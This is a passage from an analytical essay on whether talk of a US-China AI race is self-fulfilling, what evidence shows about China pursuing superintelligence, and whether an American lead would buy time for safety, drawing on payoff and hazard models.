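In the payoff example, calling AI development a race could start one if the risk of losing control is 20%. At that risk, a state does better by racing only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to race. Suppose both governments put the chance at 50%, so both hold back. Then a persuasive essay raises both estimates to 70%. Both now race, although their aims and technology have not changed, and each takes the other's conduct as proof that the essay was right. If defeat scores −50 instead of −10, the threshold falls from 60% to 33%, so making a Chinese victory sound more frightening also makes a race easier to start. At a 5% risk, though, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each state does better by racing whatever it expects its rival to do. Someone who thinks the risk is that small can consistently regard warnings of a race as harmless forecasts.

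### Four ways the talk could work

Race talk could alarm Beijing, excuse corner-cutting at home, discredit negotiation, or draw in money and state backing.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether his essay might wake China up. According to the commentator Richard Hanania, Aschenbrenner acknowledged a tough trade-off and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read it. Hanania thinks this misses the danger, because the essay could influence Chinese officials who never read it. If it persuades Washington to see AI mainly as a matter of national security, Beijing may adopt the same view. He thinks governments often copy one another without calculating what would serve them best. Chinese leaders could have tried to gain an edge through genetic engineering, for example, but no other country was doing so. When the scientist He Jiankui created a gene-edited baby, Western ethicists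 protested and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Hanania would quietly tighten security at American laboratories without making a fuss about China.

His examples show that Chinese policy sometimes follows Western opinion, but AI is much harder to overlook than embryo editing. Aschenbrenner expects soaring revenues and trillion-dollar data centres to get Beijing's attention whatever anyone writes.

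Worries about corner-cutting predate both essays. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including neglect of safety and a greater chance of conflict. It also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. *Killer Apps* (Center for a New American Security, 2019) warned that talk of an "AI arms race" misjudged the risks of AI and added new ones.

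Companies have used China as an argument against safety rules. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that if the United States relaxed its standards because it felt vulnerable, it could become more vulnerable, since adversaries could exploit weaknesses in unreliable AI used in its infrastructure and defences.

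Calling AI development a race can also hinder people who want to negotiate. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in the summer of 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai, and the plan opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reported that one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. These are anecdotes, and neither concerns the two essays directly. But they show how the prediction of a race could become harder to disprove, because the people best placed to disprove it face difficulty or criticism when they try.

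CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes declarations of an arms race as political rhetoric, often used to push for more spending. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner's own investment fund had reportedly grown to more than $1.5 billion by 2026, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres.

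None of this shows that he is insincere. Biggs observes that the most convincing advocates believe what they say, so a market can reward a false belief without anyone lying. The extra money may not even buy a bigger lead. An article in Lawfare argues that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that when the leader speeds up, its competitors often catch up sooner.

### "Against Aschenbrenner"

Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, made the most developed version of the charge in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024). He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI safety write, six weeks after "Situational Awareness" came out. His argument starts from securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. A speaker securitises an issue by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something, usually the nation,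 so that extraordinary measures become acceptable. This works only if the audience accepts the claim.

Futerman imagines a coal plant near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant, but if a missile killed five people, the neighbour might bomb the launch site. He concludes that the number of deaths doesn't determine what counts as a security threat. That is true, but a missile is also evidence of hostile intent, and more missiles may follow. Futerman grants that material facts make some issues easier to securitise, but he thinks what people say about them is decisive. One commenter, Charlie Harrison, doubted this and thought military and economic incentives might matter as much or more.

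Futerman took his history from the late Nathan Sears, a political scientist who wrote his dissertation on existential threats. Sears asked why states so often fail to act on dangers to all of humanity. He found two competing stories, one in which humanity is in danger and must cooperate, and another in which the nation is in danger and must get ahead of its rivals. When the second prevails among the great powers, they fear one another more than the common threat and fail to deal with it. By Futerman's account, Sears examined ten cases, and the partial successes included the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons.

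The dissertation's abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three detailed case studies: the control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968–72, and AI since 2014. The convention is the most encouraging for safety advocates, because the powers negotiated it during the Cold War.

But in Sears's theory, the winning story also depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence, and what leaders believe about the threat. The effect of a story is hard to separate from the effect of the technology. The atomic bomb offered an enormous military advantage, while no country stood to gain one from destroying the ozone layer. Governments may have talked about national survival in the 1940s because the bomb really did threaten it. If superintelligence is more like the bomb, the story will be harder to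 change.

Futerman accuses Aschenbrenner of telling the more dangerous story. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in "Situational Awareness" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly referred to the danger from AGI, while three referred to an "existential race" with China. The counts reflect Aschenbrenner's emphasis only crudely, since counting "humanity" misses most of the chapter he devoted to alignment.

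Futerman mainly argues that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he claims to describe. Aschenbrenner insists that his government AGI project is mainly a forecast. Futerman replies that the project is unlikely to happen unless people first persuade Washington that national survival depends on it, which the essay tries to do. If AGI turns out to be too expensive for private companies, then without such persuasion it would arrive much later, and governments could pause it simply by declining to fund it. This last part of the argument is weaker now, because by 2026 American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres without a Manhattan Project.

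His point about mixing forecast with advocacy is stronger. Biggs notes that Marxists drew the same kind of energy from believing that revolution was inevitable and that they should therefore bring it about. Aschenbrenner likewise predicts the project and plainly wants it. Futerman also sees a practical problem with the healthy lead. The government must first come to regard supremacy in AI as a matter of survival in order to build the lead, and must then agree to slow down in order to use it for safety.

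### The missile gap and the German bomb

Americans have raced against a nonexistent lead before. Belfield and Ruhl (2022) describe the case in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. They feared that it could blackmail the world or launch a successful first strike, so they pressed for a crash programme. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four of these missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The army and navy had doubted the gap, but officials had sidelined their views.

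The American missile programme didn't put the Soviets ahead, so the missile gap wasn't strictly a self-fulfilling prophecy. But Belfield and Ruhl object that the programme sped up the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later considered his part in it the greatest mistake of his life.

The atomic bomb is a closer fit. Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In June 1942, however, Hitler decided against a crash programme after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years. The Americans carried on, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. By then the war with Japan had given the government another reason to continue. Belfield and Ruhl argue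 that without the American project the Soviets could not have stolen its secrets and built their own bomb so quickly. The effort to beat Germany thus helped start a real race with the Soviet Union.

Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to urge the government on, given how little anyone knew about the German programme in 1942. They also accept that some crash programmes are justified. Two false alarms are too few to show how often such alarms are false, but the German case shows that a project can continue after the fear that prompted it has passed. Anyone who starts racing as a precaution needs a way to find out whether the rival has stopped.

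### Did the rivalry come first?

Several of Futerman's readers thought he should have been arguing about facts rather than stories. Stephen Clare pointed out that Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and rejected it because of the risk that a country would break out of it. That is a claim about incentives, and a critic has to show that it is wrong. Futerman admitted that he had overlooked the passage, though he still found its reasoning too thin. Clare also thought Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation, but he replied that treating AI as a security issue has to be compared with attempting cooperation, which might collapse and could carry dangers of its own.

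Another reader, posting as jacobjacob, agreed with many of Aschenbrenner's predictions but felt that he had written the essay to bring about the future it described. The reader disliked its talk of an enlightened inner circle and an "inevitable" outcome. Joseph Miller answered that these were factual claims and that there was nothing wrong with making them if they were true. That answer works for claims about who understood AI in 2024, but less well for claims about what governments will do, because a prediction could come true only because it persuaded governments to act that way.

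The rivalry predates Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's essays, so they can't have started it. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence circles and companies were soon talking about a race. In October 2022, twenty months before "Situational Awareness", the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about race rhetoric, acknowledged that it partly reflected real changes in strategy.

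The two essays could still have changed what the United States and China were competing over. Countries can compete over chips, exports and military software for decades without rushing to build superintelligence. The chip controls came before the essays, but that doesn't rule out earlier race talk as a cause of the competition. Transformer reports that American fears of losing an AI race go back to 2017, before the controls.

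One essay is also a small cause among many, and Futerman noted that an article in The Economist about "situational awareness" didn't name Aschenbrenner. But every depositor in a bank run could make the same excuse, since no single withdrawal brings down the bank. Essays also do change minds. One commenter reported that "Situational Awareness" had moved them strongly towards the national security approach and that Futerman's reply had left them "a little chastened". This doesn't show how far the essays influenced government.

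The hardest reply for safety advocates to answer is that silence wouldn't stop a determined rival. If China is going to race anyway, Americans who keep quiet about it may be unprepared. Biggs explains why this reasoning is powerful in a bank run. A depositor who withdraws money needlessly loses very little, while one who wrongly stays put can lose everything, so it makes sense to act even on a rumour. Racing to superintelligence is far riskier than withdrawing savings, since it could cause a loss of control that holding back would have avoided. Improving security at the laboratories is a much closer parallel, and Hanania and Aschenbrenner both recommend it.

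Merton also did not think that correcting people's beliefs would usually be enough. He credited institutions with ending the American bank panics. In the years around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 banks a year suspended operations. After the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average fell to 28. Insured depositors no longer had to fear losing their money if others rushed to withdraw theirs. If the AI race works in a similar way, giving each government some means of checking what the other is doing would help more than writing gentler essays.

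### Telling a forecast from a self-fulfilling one

Merton tested one prophecy by looking at what happened when people stopped acting on it. After the First World War, white trade unionists excluded Black workers, saying they were strikebreakers. Many of them could find no other jobs and did break strikes. In industries where the unions later admitted them, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared. If the unionists had only been forecasting accurately, admitting Black workers would not have reduced strikebreaking.

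We can't observe what would have happened without the two essays, but Chinese records could help show whether talk of a race brought one about. Suppose Beijing launches a crash programme for superintelligence. If its internal papers show that leaders had been content to wait until American officials declared a race, and acted because of that declaration, the safety advocates would have a strong case. If the papers focus on what the latest models can do, or show that the decision came before the American talk, Aschenbrenner's forecast would look sound. If they mainly cite the chip controls, then American policy mattered more than American rhetoric. A programme that continued unchanged after Washington softened its rhetoric and policies would also count against the claim that talk of a race was self-fulfilling. By the spring of 2026, Transformer had found no concerted effort by Beijing to centralise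 computing power, which such a programme would need. On that evidence, Beijing had not yet started one, whatever effect the talk of a race had in America.

Such evidence needs careful reading. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI and that others may then spend heavily trying to match it. Chips and power stations are harder to fake than announcements. Merton's bank run is also less clear-cut than it looks. Economic historians who studied the Chicago banking panic of 1932 found that the banks that failed had already differed in fundamental ways from those that survived. Biggs reports little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Many of the frightened depositors may therefore have been right that their bank was in trouble.

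Biggs also suggests asking whether people would act differently if they understood how their beliefs were shaping events. Two governments that both put the risk of losing control at 20% would have good reason to reassure each other once they understood this. If both put the risk at 5%, they could still race even if they understood it fully.

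## Was China racing for superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner advised Americans to plan for a full Chinese effort, although he admitted that he didn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. Later evidence makes those intentions clearer, but people who say that China is racing can mean three things: that Chinese companies compete with American ones to sell AI products, that the Chinese government wants its country to lead the world in AI, as it does in other industries, or that the government is trying to build superintelligence before the United States. The first two are clearly true. The case for racing China relies mostly on the third, and there is little evidence for it.

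### What was known in 2024

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 shows an ambition of the second kind. In 2024 it was still some way from that goal. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a study of how people in both countries discussed the most powerful AI, found that most Chinese language models lagged "quite a bit behind". It put the Chinese AI market at about $40 billion in 2022 and the American one at $104 billion. The two countries were much closer in talent, with 26% of the world's top AI researchers coming from China and 28% from the United States. Aschenbrenner himself noted that Yi-Large, a Chinese model, had reached GPT-4's level more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4.

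Chinese officials and scientists had also begun to talk about the dangers. In November 2023 China, the United States and more than two dozen other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm. In May 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Western colleagues warned in *Science* that humans could lose control of AI. In July a Communist Party resolution that Xi Jinping helped to draft proposed an oversight system for AI "security". The Chinese word for security also means safety, so the resolution could have referred to AI escaping human control, threats to the party, or both.

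Anyone could see in 2024 that China wanted to be an AI power. Nobody had pointed to a government programme for superintelligence.

### DeepSeek and the AI+ initiative

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that soon matched the best American system, though only briefly. DeepSeek had spent a fraction of what the leading American laboratories were spending, and American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value on the news. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that R1 showed how competitive the race was.

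Premier Li Qiang announced AI+, an initiative to get businesses to use AI, in March 2024, three months before "Situational Awareness" came out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that the government pushed AI+ harder after the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu released strong models. They saw no sign of a major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project, and reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent.

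The official documents fit this account. According to Transformer, the AI+ plan contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. It is modelled on Internet+, a 2015 plan to spread the internet through Chinese industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that China will explore its "development paths". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which are technologies that countries compete over but that don't allow the first country to build them to disarm the rest.

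In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Rendall et al. add that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the same argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the existing race to AGI is mainly among American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true.

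These sources aren't independent of one another. The Transformer article is based on research its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and his co-authors cite them both. But the official plans are public, and specialists outside this circle read them in much the same way. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, for example, told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

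### Signs of a bigger ambition

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines* cites a Bank of China announcement of a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Even Rendall and his co-authors, who doubt that China is racing, cite an NBC report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The Chinese military is also buying AI. It has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on keeping a lead over China.

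The founders' ambitions matter most because a company could build superintelligence without a government plan. But their companies had little money by American standards. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including Yao, also doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and think it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

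Beijing's treatment of American chips is harder to reconcile with a race for superintelligence. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its powerful H200 chips in return for a 25% cut of the revenue. The Chinese government discouraged and delayed the imports, apparently to protect Huawei's market. A government that expected a contest lasting decades might well put its own chip industry first, but one that thought superintelligence was two years away would probably have taken every chip it could get.

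All this evidence concerns what Beijing has shown in public. Rendall and his co-authors don't see the secrecy and tight controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. A small secret programme would be hard to spot, but outsiders would probably notice a large one because it would need so many chips and so much electricity.

The more serious weakness in the safety advocates' case is that China may be holding back because its leaders' advisers think AGI is far off. If so, a few startling models could change the leaders' minds. Aschenbrenner expected this when he wrote of the party "waking up" to AGI. Restraint would last longer if it came from fear of losing control, since more powerful AI would strengthen that fear.

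### How far behind were Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The contest looks closer by other measures. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that the gap had "effectively closed", that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after a year in which it had averaged 10 to 15%, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper.

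These percentages conflict less with Epoch AI's figures in months than they seem to. A student who scores 94 when the top student scores 97 is about 3% behind, but the scores don't show how long it will take to catch up. Months are therefore the better unit for an argument about a race.

The latest estimate in time comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which measures how long models with freely downloadable weights took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American model of the same kind, was 177 days behind. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published in July, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

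The gap could widen again. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that it might reach nine months. Comparisons of public models can also understate the American lead, because companies don't release all their models immediately. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners.

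The gap in computing power was much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, so it has reason to stress such figures, but it also reports that executives at top Chinese labs say the chip shortage is their main constraint.

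Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close to the leader through talent, but also through loopholes in the export controls and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Bloomberg Intelligence stresses their efficiency, since they may give up some performance to save on computing. Both explanations are plausible, but they have different implications for a race. Companies that have learned to use computing efficiently might overtake the leader if they get more chips, while those that mainly copy its answers can follow closely but will find it harder to pass.

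A short gap between American and Chinese AI doesn't show what China is aiming for. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of strong Chinese companies competing for customers, and that competition could produce a short gap without any plan for superintelligence. The gap still matters to an American planner, because if China's leaders later decided to pursue superintelligence, their companies would start only months behind.

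### Jeffrey Ding on deadlines and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Americans exaggerate how much those months matter. His May 2026 newsletter, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI #360), compares the view of the competition that Anthropic sets out in "2028" to religious dogma and questions seven of its assumptions.

Ding first objects to Anthropic's changing deadlines. He argues that each new one lets the company invoke an emergency for its own purposes. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Sixteen months later, Anthropic described a decisive contest that would run until 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has heard throughout that AGI is two years away.

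His example is a little unfair, because Anthropic wrote that it expected transformative AI by 2028, which is consistent with Amodei's earlier dates. A history of premature warnings is a good reason to distrust the next one, but it can't show that AGI is far off.

Ding's argument about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army, has more evidence behind it. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through spectacular weapons. Anthropic wrote that a government could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years", but Ding thinks AI will also require people to reorganise their work. Three engineers at OpenAI who built a product without writing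 any code by hand spent every Friday for a time cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and an entire economy or army would have far more to reorganise.

He also doubts that China would put good models to use faster than the United States. China has giant cloud computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at only half the American rate. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that the Chinese military lags well behind the American one in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently with civilian industry.

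Ding argues that the case for chip controls weakens if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power. The benefit of slowing China for a year or two shrinks, while the harm from pushing it to build its own chip industry has time to grow.

One of Ding's readers admired the book but thought the post made an analytical mistake by not taking seriously the chance that AI would improve enormously in a short time. The reader complained that, apart from one sentence, Ding dismissed the possibility of AI speeding up its own development. Ding did acknowledge that such self-improvement might make AI different from earlier technologies, but he cited the OpenAI experiment as a reason to expect delays anyway.

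An intelligence explosion could start inside a few companies that already use AI to write their code, without hospitals, factories or army units having to adopt anything first. Ding's history is a better guide to what would happen next, because superhuman designs for drones or missile defences would still have to go through testing, production and training. He therefore gives a strong reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would bring military dominance, but a much weaker reason to doubt that superintelligence could arrive soon.

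Beijing's emphasis on adoption is sensible if he is right, and a country that reaches superintelligence a few months late would lose little. But if the reader is right, the emphasis is a mistake that Beijing might suddenly correct.

### Scoring Aschenbrenner's forecasts

Aschenbrenner gave few dates or probabilities for his claims about China, and some of his warnings applied only if American security was poor. The scores here reflect the situation in early December 2026.

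| Forecast | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratories can become competitive | Right | They went from over a year behind GPT-4 to roughly three months behind the frontier |
| China can make enough AI chips for its needs | Wrong so far | Huawei's planned output is a small fraction of Nvidia's |
| China can outbuild America's largest training clusters | Undecided | China has plentiful electricity, but American companies are spending far more on data centres |
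| China will steal the key algorithms | Undecided | Other explanations cover most of what is known, but successful spying stays secret |
| China could steal a model and start its own intelligence explosion | Undecided | There is no public sign of one |
| The party will wake up to AGI and compete all-out | Undecided | There was no visible programme, but he set no date |
| The arrival of AGI could coincide with a war over Taiwan around 2027 | Undecided | The date is still to come |

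He deserves the most credit for his first forecast, since many people in 2024 thought export controls had put China out of contention. He was wrong about chips because he underrated those controls, even though he called them "incredibly prescient". The older manufacturing process he was counting on proved adequate, but China couldn't make nearly enough chips with it. He had said that the quantity was an open question.

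Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would steal algorithms is the hardest to judge. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing the company's secrets, but those secrets concerned AI chips and the systems that run them. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, takes DeepSeek's success as evidence that algorithms spread through published papers and reverse engineering. Anthropic, which would have good reason to publicise a theft, puts more weight on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Aschenbrenner may have been right that the United States would lose much of its lead in algorithms but wrong about how. The difference matters because guarding laboratories against spies does little to stop people learning from published research or from a model's answers.

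Aschenbrenner's forecast that the party would wake up matters most to the case for racing. Much of what he expected to bring this about, including the early automation of software engineering, had happened by late 2026, but Beijing still had no visible programme. This makes his forecast less likely but doesn't refute it. Similarly, in Dubach's scorecard of the whole essay, which covers events up to May 2026, most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure were coming true, while most of what he expected governments to do had not happened.

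### What drove the Chinese effort?

China's effort in AI did grow after 2024, in products, in adoption and in home-made chips. Each of these has its own likely causes.

Commercial and technical success best explains the push for adoption. AI+ began before either essay appeared, and the government expanded it after Chinese companies showed they could build strong models at low cost. American talk of a race may have added some urgency, but the plan's stated aims are economic.

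Chip controls probably did the most to strengthen China's drive for self-sufficiency. The Biden administration tightened them steadily for two years after October 2022, and in April 2025 the United States banned even the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, as Paul Triolo recounts in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. That experience gives China good reason not to depend on the H200. But the controls can't have started the drive, because China had launched its national chip fund and its Made in China 2025 plan years earlier. Nobody can say how much slower the effort would have been without them. The chip shortage also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to make their models efficient.

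The effect of American rhetoric is the hardest to trace. Chinese talk of superintelligence became noticeable in the autumn of 2025, after the two essays, DeepSeek's success and the H20 ban, so the timing fits all three explanations. The reported travel advice could be a response to threats in speeches, to export controls, or to an ordinary fear that experts would give away secrets. The Chinese records that could settle the matter aren't public.

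The lack of a visible Chinese state drive for superintelligence is awkward for both sides. Between 2024 and 2026 American officials declared a race and American companies built data centres on an enormous scale. Some sign of a Chinese national programme should probably have appeared by then if China were bound to race whatever America did, and American talk of a race should have produced one if talk were enough to start a race. Each side can answer that it is still early. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (September 2026) described both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the dangers. That was accurate about companies competing over AI models, but it left open whether either government had decided to try to reach superintelligence first.

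## Would a lead over China buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that aligning a superintelligence will take time, and that a country in a close race with a rival won't have that time. He concludes that the United States must be well ahead, ideally by two years. In December 2026 the closest Chinese model was about three months behind. But even a long lead helps safety only if somebody is willing and able to give some of it up by slowing down.

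### The case for being well ahead

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a healthy lead of two years would give the United States time to stop for six months if something looked wrong. With a lead of only two months, it would have "no margin at all for safety". American researchers would expect China to overtake them if they stopped to check whether they still controlled their systems, so they would press on. He thinks even a narrow American win would probably be pyrrhic, because both countries would keep producing new weapons that undermine deterrence.

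The longer lead would also leave time to deal with other dangers. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make terrible weapons cheap, including diseases that North Korea or a terrorist group might design. He wants the leader in AI to use its position to stop such weapons from spreading.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei described a different use for a lead. He judged that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at a much lower cost. He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by devoting more talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Since AI can help build smarter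 AI, they might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

"Machines of Loving Grace" doesn't propose a pause. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead it can partly give up for safety, whereas Amodei hoped the lead would grow. A country can't use the same months both to slow down for safety and to extend its lead.

In "2028", a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic included safety in its case for a lead over China. It said American models were "at least several months ahead" and thought Washington could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in the export controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. It warned that in a neck-and-neck race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would be afraid to regulate.

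As evidence that Chinese companies were less careful, Anthropic reported that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When testers used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer an American winner, but they don't show that close competition made anyone careless. The paper was also a piece of lobbying, and Ding found it dogmatic. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that Anthropic released the paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls.

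In the paper's hopeful version of 2028, the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. But American companies are still releasing dramatically better models, the lead is still growing, and no one has used any of it to pause development.

### What would a six-month pause cost?

A seven-month lead means China needs seven months to reach the United States' current level. If American developers stop and China continues at the same pace, the lead shrinks by a month every month. The table shows this for leads of two months, seven months (the average Epoch AI has measured since 2023), and 24 months (the lead Aschenbrenner wanted).

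| American lead | After a six-month pause | If China doubles its pace during the pause | Chance of catastrophe if the whole lead goes on a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | China leads by 4 | China leads by 10 | 69% |
| 7 months | US leads by 1 | China leads by 5 | 54% |
| 24 months | US leads by 18 | US leads by 12 | 18% |

The last column uses a model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrations, not estimates.

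The model adds up the danger over time as a cumulative hazard, *H*, from which the chance of catastrophe follows:

P(catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−*H*)

An *H* of 1.39 gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. If developers pause at the start of the period while safety research continues, each month of research cuts the future danger by about 8%, so roughly 60% of it remains after six months. Adding a little for the risk from AI that already exists gives an *H* of about 0.84, or a 57% chance of catastrophe.

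The 8% is a guess based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a strict safety regime would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. If alignment research turns out to be harder than assumed, a pause will reduce the risk by less. The calculation also leaves out any danger from Chinese AI.

Even so, the numbers support Aschenbrenner's case. A country with a two-year lead could pause for a year, reduce the risk to 40%, and still be a year ahead. With a seven-month lead, it could pause for six months but would then be only one month ahead, too little for the military dominance that he also expects a lead to provide. At the three-month gap of December 2026, a six-month pause would put China three months ahead.

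Developers could also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, laboratories race by putting half their computing power into making AI more capable. Cutting that share to a quarter delays the final stage by only about four months, because computing power keeps growing and extra research brings diminishing returns. The risk falls to 66%. But the pace that would be best for three laboratories acting together stretches the 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk to about 6%. The extra 51 months are more than twice the longest lead Anthropic hopes for.

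### Why a close race makes teams careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a team would give up to win a race to build AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

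Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to mean how much a team minds losing to a rival. At zero enmity, a team considers a rival's working AI as good as its own, and at an enmity of 1, as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader can be only so careful before the second team finds it worthwhile to take risks and overtake. The limit is:

leader's safety = gap in skill ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

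If the gap is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a working AI, which is worth 0.5 to the loser, so its expected payoff is also 0.3. The second team therefore gains nothing by taking the risk.

The next table shows the probability of disaster when each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely.

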